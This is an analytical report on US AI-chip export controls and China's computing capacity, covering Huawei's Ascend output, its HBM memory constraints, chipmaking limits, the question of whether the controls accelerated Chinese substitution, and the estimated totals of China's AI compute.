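Both versions perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each counts as about 0.51 H100e. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. Nvidia's 2026 chips, mostly from the newer Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations, average 3.9 H100e each.

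Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total, since Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's figure rises to only 6 percent of Nvidia's at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence ranges most favorable to Huawei.

Each type of Ascend chip has its own source of memory. Each H100e figure in the table is the number of units multiplied by the chip's rated speed. The figures add up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

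| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the total but more than two-fifths of the computing capacity, because the older 910C has a higher rating in H100 equivalents (H100e) than the 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Huawei reduced them to about 400 mm² for the 950, probably because too many of SMIC's large dies are defective. If half of SMIC's 665 mm² dies worked, about 66 percent of its 400 mm² dies would, assuming that defects fall at random. The computing capacity of chips with Chinese HBM equals only about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's.

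Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity. On that basis, all Chinese makers together will produce roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output. That would fully replace the withheld chips only if Chinese companies would have bought less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output without the controls. This seems very unlikely, since China bought 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 even under restrictions, according to IDC.

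The gap is smaller relative to price. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips tie on memory speed per dollar. If the $20,000 doesn't already include Huawei's 60 percent price rise, the B300 leads on memory speed per dollar too.

### The memory shortage

The leftover foreign HBM in the table comes from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese companies imported before the controls of December 2024 took full effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. Each 910B needs four stacks, and each 910C needs eight. Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for one package in five that failed in assembly. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000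 more 910Cs at a similar failure rate. HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stock to make another 150,000. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

The smuggling figures are much weaker. Epoch AI based its estimate on the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It treated revenue above the normal level as smuggling, converted it to memory at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believe that the two companies had stopped by September 2025. But *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that Chinese companies still obtain HBM3, the generation used in the H100. Some of it passes through partner companies in third countries, which ship partly assembled modules that the rules don't treat as finished accelerators. Someone in China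 then removes the memory and mounts it beside a Chinese processor.

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. HBM is made by stacking DRAM chips. At the end of 2025, CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month but used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the number used for HBM to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

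Most of that HBM is currently unusable. They estimate that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, which leaves about a quarter of the potential output. An eight-layer stack would have a 70 percent yield if each layer had a 4.4 percent chance of failing. At that rate, the 12-layer stacks used in Nvidia's newer chips would have a yield of only 58 percent.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has raised prices so much that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing sets out how it will spend 29.5 billion yuan and does not mention HBM. China's HBM shortage is therefore partly the result of a business decision, which Beijing could overrule, since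 state investors own more than 30 percent of CXMT. Wang and colleagues already include some government pressure in their forecast.

The Chinese government also seems to see memory as the main obstacle. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

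The same team predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, because CXMT would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They were nearly right about Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI now estimates is enough for 240,000 chips. But they did not foresee that Huawei would build half its chips without HBM. They had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei got around this by using it only for prefill. They also expected the foreign stock to run out sooner.

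The 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM is sensitive to timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Without these assumptions, Huawei could make 960,000 chips with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000, and its total would rise to about 1.24 million H100e, which is still 5.4 percent of Nvidia's output.

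### Transistor density

Huawei can get enough processor dies for now. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and 80,000 in 2027. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need 2.14 million dies, and a standard wafer fits about 140 of them. Even if only 30 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 4,250 wafers a month, or 7 percent of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SMIC also needs capacity for phone chips and other companies' chips, but Huawei is building factories of its own. Patel and colleagues calculate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

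Even with more memory, Chinese-made chips would still be limited by how much computing each one can do. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should add about 20 percent, but TSMC is advancing too, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. SMIC lags because it lacks EUV machines, which Chinese toolmakers probably won't be able to supply before 2030.

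Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 and then the 970 in late 2028. With 20 percent more transistors per square millimetre, that fourfold gain requires a factor of about 3.3 from larger dies, more dies in each package and better designs combined. Larger dies have lower yields, and a larger package wastes more good parts when it fails. Even if the plan succeeds, the 970 will only approach the speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

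Epoch AI separates the two limits by calculating what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's lead in total computing capacity is its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in computing per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total capacity | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

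Memory explains most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 the weaker chips matter almost as much.

### Faster chips and larger clusters

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next generation of Ascend chips. It will release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI expected the first large systems with the 960 only at the end of 2027, and calculated that Nvidia's best chip that year would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's. If the 960 were twice as fast as the 950, that ratio would fall to about 9.

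The earlier launch does much less to raise total output. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is building in 2026. But it computes only twice as fast, so each gigabyte supports a third less arithmetic. While HBM is scarce, moving to the 960DT could even lower Huawei's total output in H100e, though the new chip's memory is much faster.

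Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting many of them. In September 2025, Xu described a plan to meet demand with clusters of chips made on "manufacturing processes available in China" (The Star, *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China*, 2025). The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, while one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks connects 72, equivalent to about 180 H100s.

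The connections in Nvidia's and Huawei's systems are not equivalent. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to one another simultaneously at their full speed of 0.9 terabytes a second each, though the speed between racks is a ninth of that. Each chip in a Huawei SuperPoD can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip crosses several shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published figures for the speed of the whole system. The SuperPoD should work best for models made of many small "experts", since each token goes to only a few of them and the messages between chips are short.

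Clusters let a company concentrate computing power on one model, though they do not add to the total supply. According to ifeng, Huawei was testing a cluster of 256,000 cards in September. If it used 950DTs, the cluster would provide about 129,000 H100e, enough to train a very large model. Even a small national supply could therefore considerably undermine the US aim of holding back Chinese frontier AI if Beijing gave most of it to one or two laboratories.

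That would leave few chips for anyone else. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. If that is a separate project, the two need 416,000 chips, more than the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Either the projects will take well into 2027 or the estimate is too low. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, expects China to have six or seven frontier laboratories over the next two years and says that training their models takes clusters of about 200,000 cards. Six clusters of that size would need about 1.2 million cards.

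### Serving models and training them

Chinese chips have become practical for running finished models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Live use is stronger evidence than a specification sheet because users notice when a service is slow or fails. DeepSeek also published its code, so other companies can spend less time adapting their own models.

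Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than running finished models is. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In September 2026, Chinese frontier laboratories were still training mainly on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones to run the trained models.

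Liao argues that the software barrier has fallen over the past 18 months, because new programming languages let developers write code that depends less on Nvidia's tools. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some technical evidence supports the claim. Huawei redesigned the 950 to support the way Nvidia's software divides up work, and it has published much of its own software. The chip shortage also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Fixing them would get more useful work out of each chip but would not increase the number of chips.

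### What would have to change before 2030

Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), will make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That baseline excludes chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those chips a year, each twice as fast as today's, they would add the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, and Huawei's share would still be below 2 percent. Huawei compares better on memory speed, where its baseline share is 3.2 percent.

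To close the gap, China would need both more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and better chips. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2028 but its chips were only as good as forecast, Nvidia would still produce nine times as much computing capacity. If Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's but it had no more HBM than forecast, Nvidia would produce eleven times as much.

The memory forecast could prove wrong if Beijing ordered CXMT to convert most of its factories to HBM, if yields rose quickly to Korean levels, or if Washington relaxed the HBM controls. Smuggling is unlikely to make up the shortage. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China could supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

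The forecast for the chips assumes China will not have its own EUV machines by 2030 and Huawei will not be able to stack processors sooner than it plans. Huawei's stacking technique, LogicFolding, places one layer of circuits on another, so the same area holds more transistors without making them smaller. Huawei reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre in the first phone chip made this way, but it does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend processor until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

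The delay makes sense because yields fall as dies get larger. If 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good dies. With the same density of defects, only about 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work, and little more than 1 percent of two-layer stacks would have two good dies. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste.

The comparison also assumes that Nvidia will keep growing. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which would require enormous spending by data-centre companies and uninterrupted production in Taiwan. If a slump halved Nvidia's 2028 output, it would still be about 50 times Huawei's baseline. Only a long stoppage at TSMC could close the gap without any progress in China.

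China's output could still become large in absolute terms. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about seven times as much, but Huawei's would be half to four-fifths of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. Controls that preserve a large American lead may therefore not stop Chinese companies from eventually having the computing power that American companies have today.

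Huawei's Xu told reporters that the world's supply of AI chips would catch up with demand around 2029, and that China's might do so later, according to Huxiu.

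## Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Chinese companies have gained much of their home market for AI chips since 2022, but that alone does not show that the controls helped them. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, and some of the growth would have come anyway. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what China would have achieved without them, which nobody can observe.

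How much the controls sped up substitution in chipmaking tools depends on how much market share Chinese toolmakers would have gained without them. Their share of the home market rose from 10 to 15 percent before the United States and its allies tightened their controls to 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The controls added five percentage points if that share would otherwise have reached 30 percent, or 20 points if it would have stayed at 15 percent. Chinese toolmakers might also have passed 35 percent without the controls, because foreign suppliers could have kept selling them parts and expertise.

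### Customers who had no reason to switch

In that CSIS article, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls clearly accelerated substitution, mainly by changing what Chinese customers wanted. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy domestic chips and tools, with disappointing results, because the foreign ones were usually better. Weak demand held back local suppliers, since a new machine improves mostly through use in a working factory, where engineers find its faults. Once a chipmaker fears losing its American suppliers, it has a reason to buy a Chinese machine even if it is worse, as insurance against being cut off.

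Yangtze Memory (YMTC) was working to remove American technology from its production years before BIS blacklisted it in December 2022. In 2019, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people on the task full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites. YMTC was reacting to what had happened to ZTE and Huawei, so counting the rules in force at any date understates the effect of US policy on Chinese buyers.

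Officials also acted on this fear. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told Chinese telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Huawei's 2024 Pura 70 phones contained 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The paper also describes how Beijing put most of its support into manufacturing when it assumed China could keep buying Western technology, and now pays for much more chip research.

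China's national chip fund has also grown, raising about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The two larger rounds came after the action against ZTE, which is consistent with the controls having sped up substitution. But only one round came before it, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. The 2019 round was due anyway, because the first fund had committed most of its money by then.

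### Plans that came first

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's earlier study of the equipment industry, thinks the controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency but doubts that they made the country much more self-sufficient. Beijing called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in a 2006 national science plan. In 2015, its technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, a programme for replacing imports in key industries, set targets for chipmaking tools.

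| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes made in China | before 2020 |
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | before 2020 |
| 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes made in China | before 2025 |
| A Chinese immersion deep ultraviolet machine | before 2025 |
| Chinese EUV equipment | before 2030 |

A Chinese EUV project would therefore probably exist today even if ASML had been free to sell to SMIC. The state also funded its plans. The national fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura, another leading toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls.

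Shivakumar and his co-authors' view that the 35 percent market share of 2025 beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent is doubtful. That target applied to fairly advanced equipment, whereas they think the recent gains came mostly from tools for older chips, for which the target was 50 percent by 2020. The programme also missed its best-known goal, which was for Chinese-made chips to meet 70 percent of the country's demand in 2025. They met about 30 percent, despite an estimated $150 billion of public money.

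The timing of the rise in market share is unclear. Allen puts the Chinese toolmakers' share at 9.6 percent in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts it at 15 percent. By either estimate, it had hardly changed a year after the October 2022 rules. Shivakumar et al. give 25 percent for 2024. A jump of ten points or more in a year would be extraordinary in an industry where customers take years to approve a new machine, so the estimates probably define the market differently. Part of the rise may still be real, because Chinese factories had been spending their budgets on foreign machines before further controls arrived, which would have temporarily held down purchases of local ones.

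Allen's best evidence is the research and development spending of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. The accounts he collected show that it grew very fast from 2015, both before and after the controls, and that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 rules had caused the boom, growth should have sped up after they took effect. But the accounts leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, and Huawei probably had more reason than anyone to increase its spending.

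### Solar panels and electric cars

Chinese companies have also displaced foreign ones in industries without US export controls. The machines that make solar cells resemble chipmaking tools but are simpler, and the United States did not restrict their export. China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines, and Naura makes equipment for producing solar cells and chips.

Tesla helped to train its future Chinese competitors in electric cars. It began a major expansion into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. More than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory now come from within China, according to a state newspaper that CSIS quotes. The same suppliers sell to Tesla's Chinese rivals, and many of Tesla's early employees have moved to those rivals.

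These cases refute the idea that open trade keeps China dependent, but they are weaker evidence about chips because they cover only industries in which China succeeded without controls. Semiconductors before 2018 are a counterexample, since Beijing had subsidised them for years while customers kept buying abroad. Allen attributes the different outcomes in solar equipment and chip equipment mainly to the difficulty of the technology. The Tesla case does show one way controls can slow substitution, which is by cutting off foreign help. Until October 2022, American toolmakers could send engineers to help a Chinese factory with its most advanced processes, and some developed those processes under contract.

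### Studies of individual firms

Economists have tried to measure the effect by comparing Chinese firms that a US rule targeted with similar firms that it didn't. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) matched each company on the Entity List with unlisted ones whose characteristics made them about as likely to be listed (propensity score matching), then compared how the two groups changed after the listing. According to Bonnet and colleagues, who cite the study, it found more innovation among targeted Chinese firms that had relied on American imports, and less among their American suppliers. Anwar and colleagues examined government grants, research spending and company performance as possible explanations.

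If grants explain part of the increase, it matters where the money came from. A grant that Beijing would not otherwise have paid is a real effect of the controls. A grant that it moved from an unlisted firm to a listed one raises the estimate without increasing China's total effort, because the unlisted firm is in the comparison group. The estimate is just as likely to be too low, which happens if a listing frightens the whole industry, including the comparison group, into doing more research. These studies can therefore show which firms reacted most, but not how much China's total effort grew.

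The largest measured increase in Chinese firms' research and patenting followed an older and milder rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of ordinary products with military uses. Officials first chose 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) compares Chinese firms that imported the controlled products with firms that imported the dropped ones. The affected firms bought much less of the controlled goods. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patenting by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent.

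This comparison is better than most because the 18 categories had been on the original list. But officials chose which categories to drop partly by military relevance, and Beijing had adopted its 2006 science plan just before the rule. If the plan favoured militarily useful products, it could account for some of the increase. The effect may also be smaller for AI chips. A firm that lost an American component in 2007 could often buy a similar one elsewhere while it developed its own, but Chinese companies have no such alternative supplier for accelerators or EUV machines.

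Other studies find that restrictions reduced innovation by Chinese firms, at least at first. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that US sanctions reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms collaborated less with American inventors. Firms that already held many patents suffered less, as did those in sectors where Chinese technology was closer to the American level. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, uses data on Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2017. It concludes that controls at first reduced innovation by worsening the quality of imports, shrinking foreign sales and crowding out research spending, but in the long run forced companies to do more of their own research.

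The findings may conflict partly because the teams studied different firms. A company such as Huawei, with thousands of engineers and a large stock of patents, can respond to a cut-off by inventing replacements, while a smaller firm that depended on American partners loses knowledge it cannot easily replace. That would explain the differences Cao found between firms, and it implies that blacklisting is most likely to backfire when the target is a strong company.

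*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) looks at whole fields of technology instead of firms, comparing patent applications in the fields that US policy restricted with those in other fields. In the restricted fields, American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent, while applications by Chinese inventors did not change significantly. If the controls had caused a large increase in Chinese invention in those fields, some of it should have appeared in the patent applications.

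Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that after a Chinese company was put on the Entity List, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 percent relative to the market and its American suppliers' shares fell 2.93 percent. Investors were only predicting new orders for the Chinese suppliers, however. State-owned companies led the rise in innovation among these suppliers, which suggests that Beijing directed much of the response, though it could have directed the same companies without any listing.

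The evidence on American suppliers' innovation is mixed too. Anwar found a decline, but a CSIS study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect. Chinese firms would catch up more easily if their American rivals slowed down, but it is not established that the American firms have.

### Patents and company statements

A company can patent an invention that nobody can yet manufacture. Huawei filed a patent in 2022 titled "Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Lithography", and China still has no EUV machine in production. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT most need to know how to raise the yield of a difficult process, and patents leave out much of this knowledge because companies generally keep it secret.

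Chinese patent counts are particularly hard to interpret because officials have long rewarded companies for filing. Citations could separate important patents from trivial ones, or show which rely on American science, but *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) points out that the patent families researchers have used to trace such citations cover only 1 percent of patents filed in China. The paper therefore compares the wording of all 6.7 million patents for inventions produced in China with that of scientific papers. Shared phrases can show where an idea probably came from, but not whether an export control made a company pursue it.

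What companies say has a different weakness. Columbia economist Jesse Schreger finds that Chinese firms facing export controls become significantly more likely to change suppliers and invest in domestic alternatives, according to Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026). This is good evidence that firms react to controls, but it doesn't show whether the alternatives work or whether the same firms would have switched a few years later for a lower price.

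Companies also have interests in the debate. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would be growing much faster if Chinese customers were not removing American equipment. But the toolmakers can't tell whether they lost orders because of the controls, a subsidy or an instruction from Beijing, and they gain if Washington blames the controls. Huawei's executives have credited US policy with the company's transformation, which makes the sanctions look futile. YMTC's decision to assign 800 people to the problem is more convincing than any of these statements because it cost the company money.

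### Beijing limits Nvidia's sales

If the controls drive substitution, relaxing them should slow it down. The Trump administration has relaxed them twice. When it allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. The administration later approved sales of the much stronger H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

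Beijing then relented slightly in July, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The H200s were for training, and officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

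BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong by mid-July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

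Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them, but she gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

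The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the sales Kress reported. Either the anonymous sources overstated the number of chips, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold to China. If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing capacity as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

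Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite their government's reluctance. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Some chips were coming in through intermediaries, apparently to avoid Beijing's limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Fear of another American cut-off had not made these companies give up Nvidia.

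### Would Beijing have done this anyway?

Brookings gives four reasons for Beijing's refusal, and only one clearly depends on US policy. Washington had approved the H20, banned it and approved it again, so Chinese officials no longer trusted it to keep any chip available. The other reasons are that Beijing cares more about having its own chips than about having the best models soon, that Chinese companies can increasingly work around the shortage, and that officials expect more benefit from spreading adequate AI through the economy than from building the most capable model first.

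Payment cards are a precedent for Chinese substitution in an industry without export controls. In the early 2000s Beijing refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although their networks worked better than China's UnionPay. UnionPay caught up while they were kept out. China lost a World Trade Organization case over the policy in 2012 but did not license Mastercard until 2020, and Visa was still waiting for a license in 2026.

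Something similar would probably have happened with AI chips eventually. But Beijing did not restrict Nvidia's sales in the years after its 2015 roadmap, when Nvidia had nearly the whole market. That may be because Beijing did not yet see American supply as a threat, or because there was no Chinese accelerator good enough to protect. Huawei had one by 2019, the year the US blacklisted it, so both explanations imply the same timing and the record doesn't show which is right.

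The H200 case therefore gives fairly clear evidence about relaxing the controls after years of conflict, but little about what would have happened if Washington had never imposed them. Selling stronger chips was supposed to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing now decides how much dependence to allow. It admits some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves other work for Chinese suppliers. Under that policy, a more generous American licence gives Chinese laboratories more computing power for frontier models and takes few orders away from Huawei.

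### More effort, less output

The controls increase China's spending on chip research but reduce the output from each yuan, so more spending does not necessarily mean more chips. Suppose the controls raised research spending by 49 percent, as the 2007 rule did among the firms it affected. If losing foreign tools, parts and advice cut the output per yuan by more than a third, China would still get less from its research than it would have without the controls (1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67).

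The controls restrict makers of older chips less than makers of advanced ones. Makers of older chips can still buy most of the foreign equipment they need, and the controls have brought them state money and customers worried about losing foreign supply. Substitution has gone furthest in these chips, and China now has about half of the world's capacity to make them. US policy plausibly sped this up, although the subsidies would have funded many of the same factories anyway.

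The controls have raised demand for Chinese-made advanced chips but withheld the means of making them. Even Shivakumar and his co-authors, who stress the acceleration, accept that the equipment controls have kept China from getting much beyond 7 nanometres. They also mention that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, but most of that year had passed before the October rules, so the fall is not good evidence of the rules' effect. China's substitution effort is plainly large. Former ASML engineers have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen using parts from old ASML machines. In January 2026 Zhejiang province set a five-year goal of designing and making chips and equipment at 7 to 3 nanometres, but neither project has yet produced an advanced chip for sale.

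Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and left companies with worse technology, but argues that a delay is not a success if it ends with a stronger competitor. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. His argument is sound only if the competitor ends up stronger than it would have been with free access to American tools, and the history of solar panels and electric cars gives reason to doubt that. The timing of the delay also matters. Five years without enough computing power could set China back considerably if AI advances quickly in that time, but only a little if it does not.

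Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have been shifting spending to Chinese chipmakers since the remote-access rule. Because memory is still scarce, this will probably raise Huawei's prices more than its output, though higher prices would still help pay for its next generation of chips.

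## How much of the intended effect survives once every route is counted?

Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e by early 2026, roughly 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Without the controls they would probably have had more, but estimates of the difference range from zero to about 1.8 million H100e, depending mostly on how many chips one assumes they would have bought. China's share of new chips is smaller than its share of the existing stock, yet its best AI models are only months behind the American ones.

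### The combined count

ChinaTalk's supply-side count gives a median and a 90 percent range for each route.

| Route | H100e | Range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

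ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of about 20 million. The limits of its range for China's total match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the true total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, 2.2 to 4 million is closer to a true 90 percent range. But the range for rented chips is probably too narrow, so the published range for the total may happen to be about right.

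Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's changes the total less than one might expect.

| Smuggling estimate used | Smuggled H100e | China's total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 2.84 million | 14% |
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 2.68 million | 13% |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 3.05 million | 15% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 3.99 million | 20% |

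The choice of smuggling estimate matters more when counting only the chips China owns, not those it rents. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of that stock under ChinaTalk's median estimate and more than half under Epoch AI's high estimate.

Much of the Chinese-made line depends on foreign parts. Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs account for about 701,000 of its 904,000 H100e. Nearly all of these chips used foreign HBM. They also needed about 1.9 million processor dies, or 2.4 million if one package in five failed in assembly. TSMC unknowingly made an estimated two to three million dies for Huawei, so it could have supplied most of what these chips needed, although SMIC was also making some. The other Chinese chipmakers contribute about 204,000 H100e, or 7 percent of China's total.

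A Chinese government figure offers a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies own 1.8 million H100s' worth of computing power. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

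### What China would have bought

Estimating what the controls withheld requires guessing how many foreign chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The obvious basis is China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales before October 2022. The calculation here uses 25 percent in one case and 15 percent in the other, both of which are assumed rather than reported figures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, when the controls were already in force, so 15 percent is a cautious lower bound.

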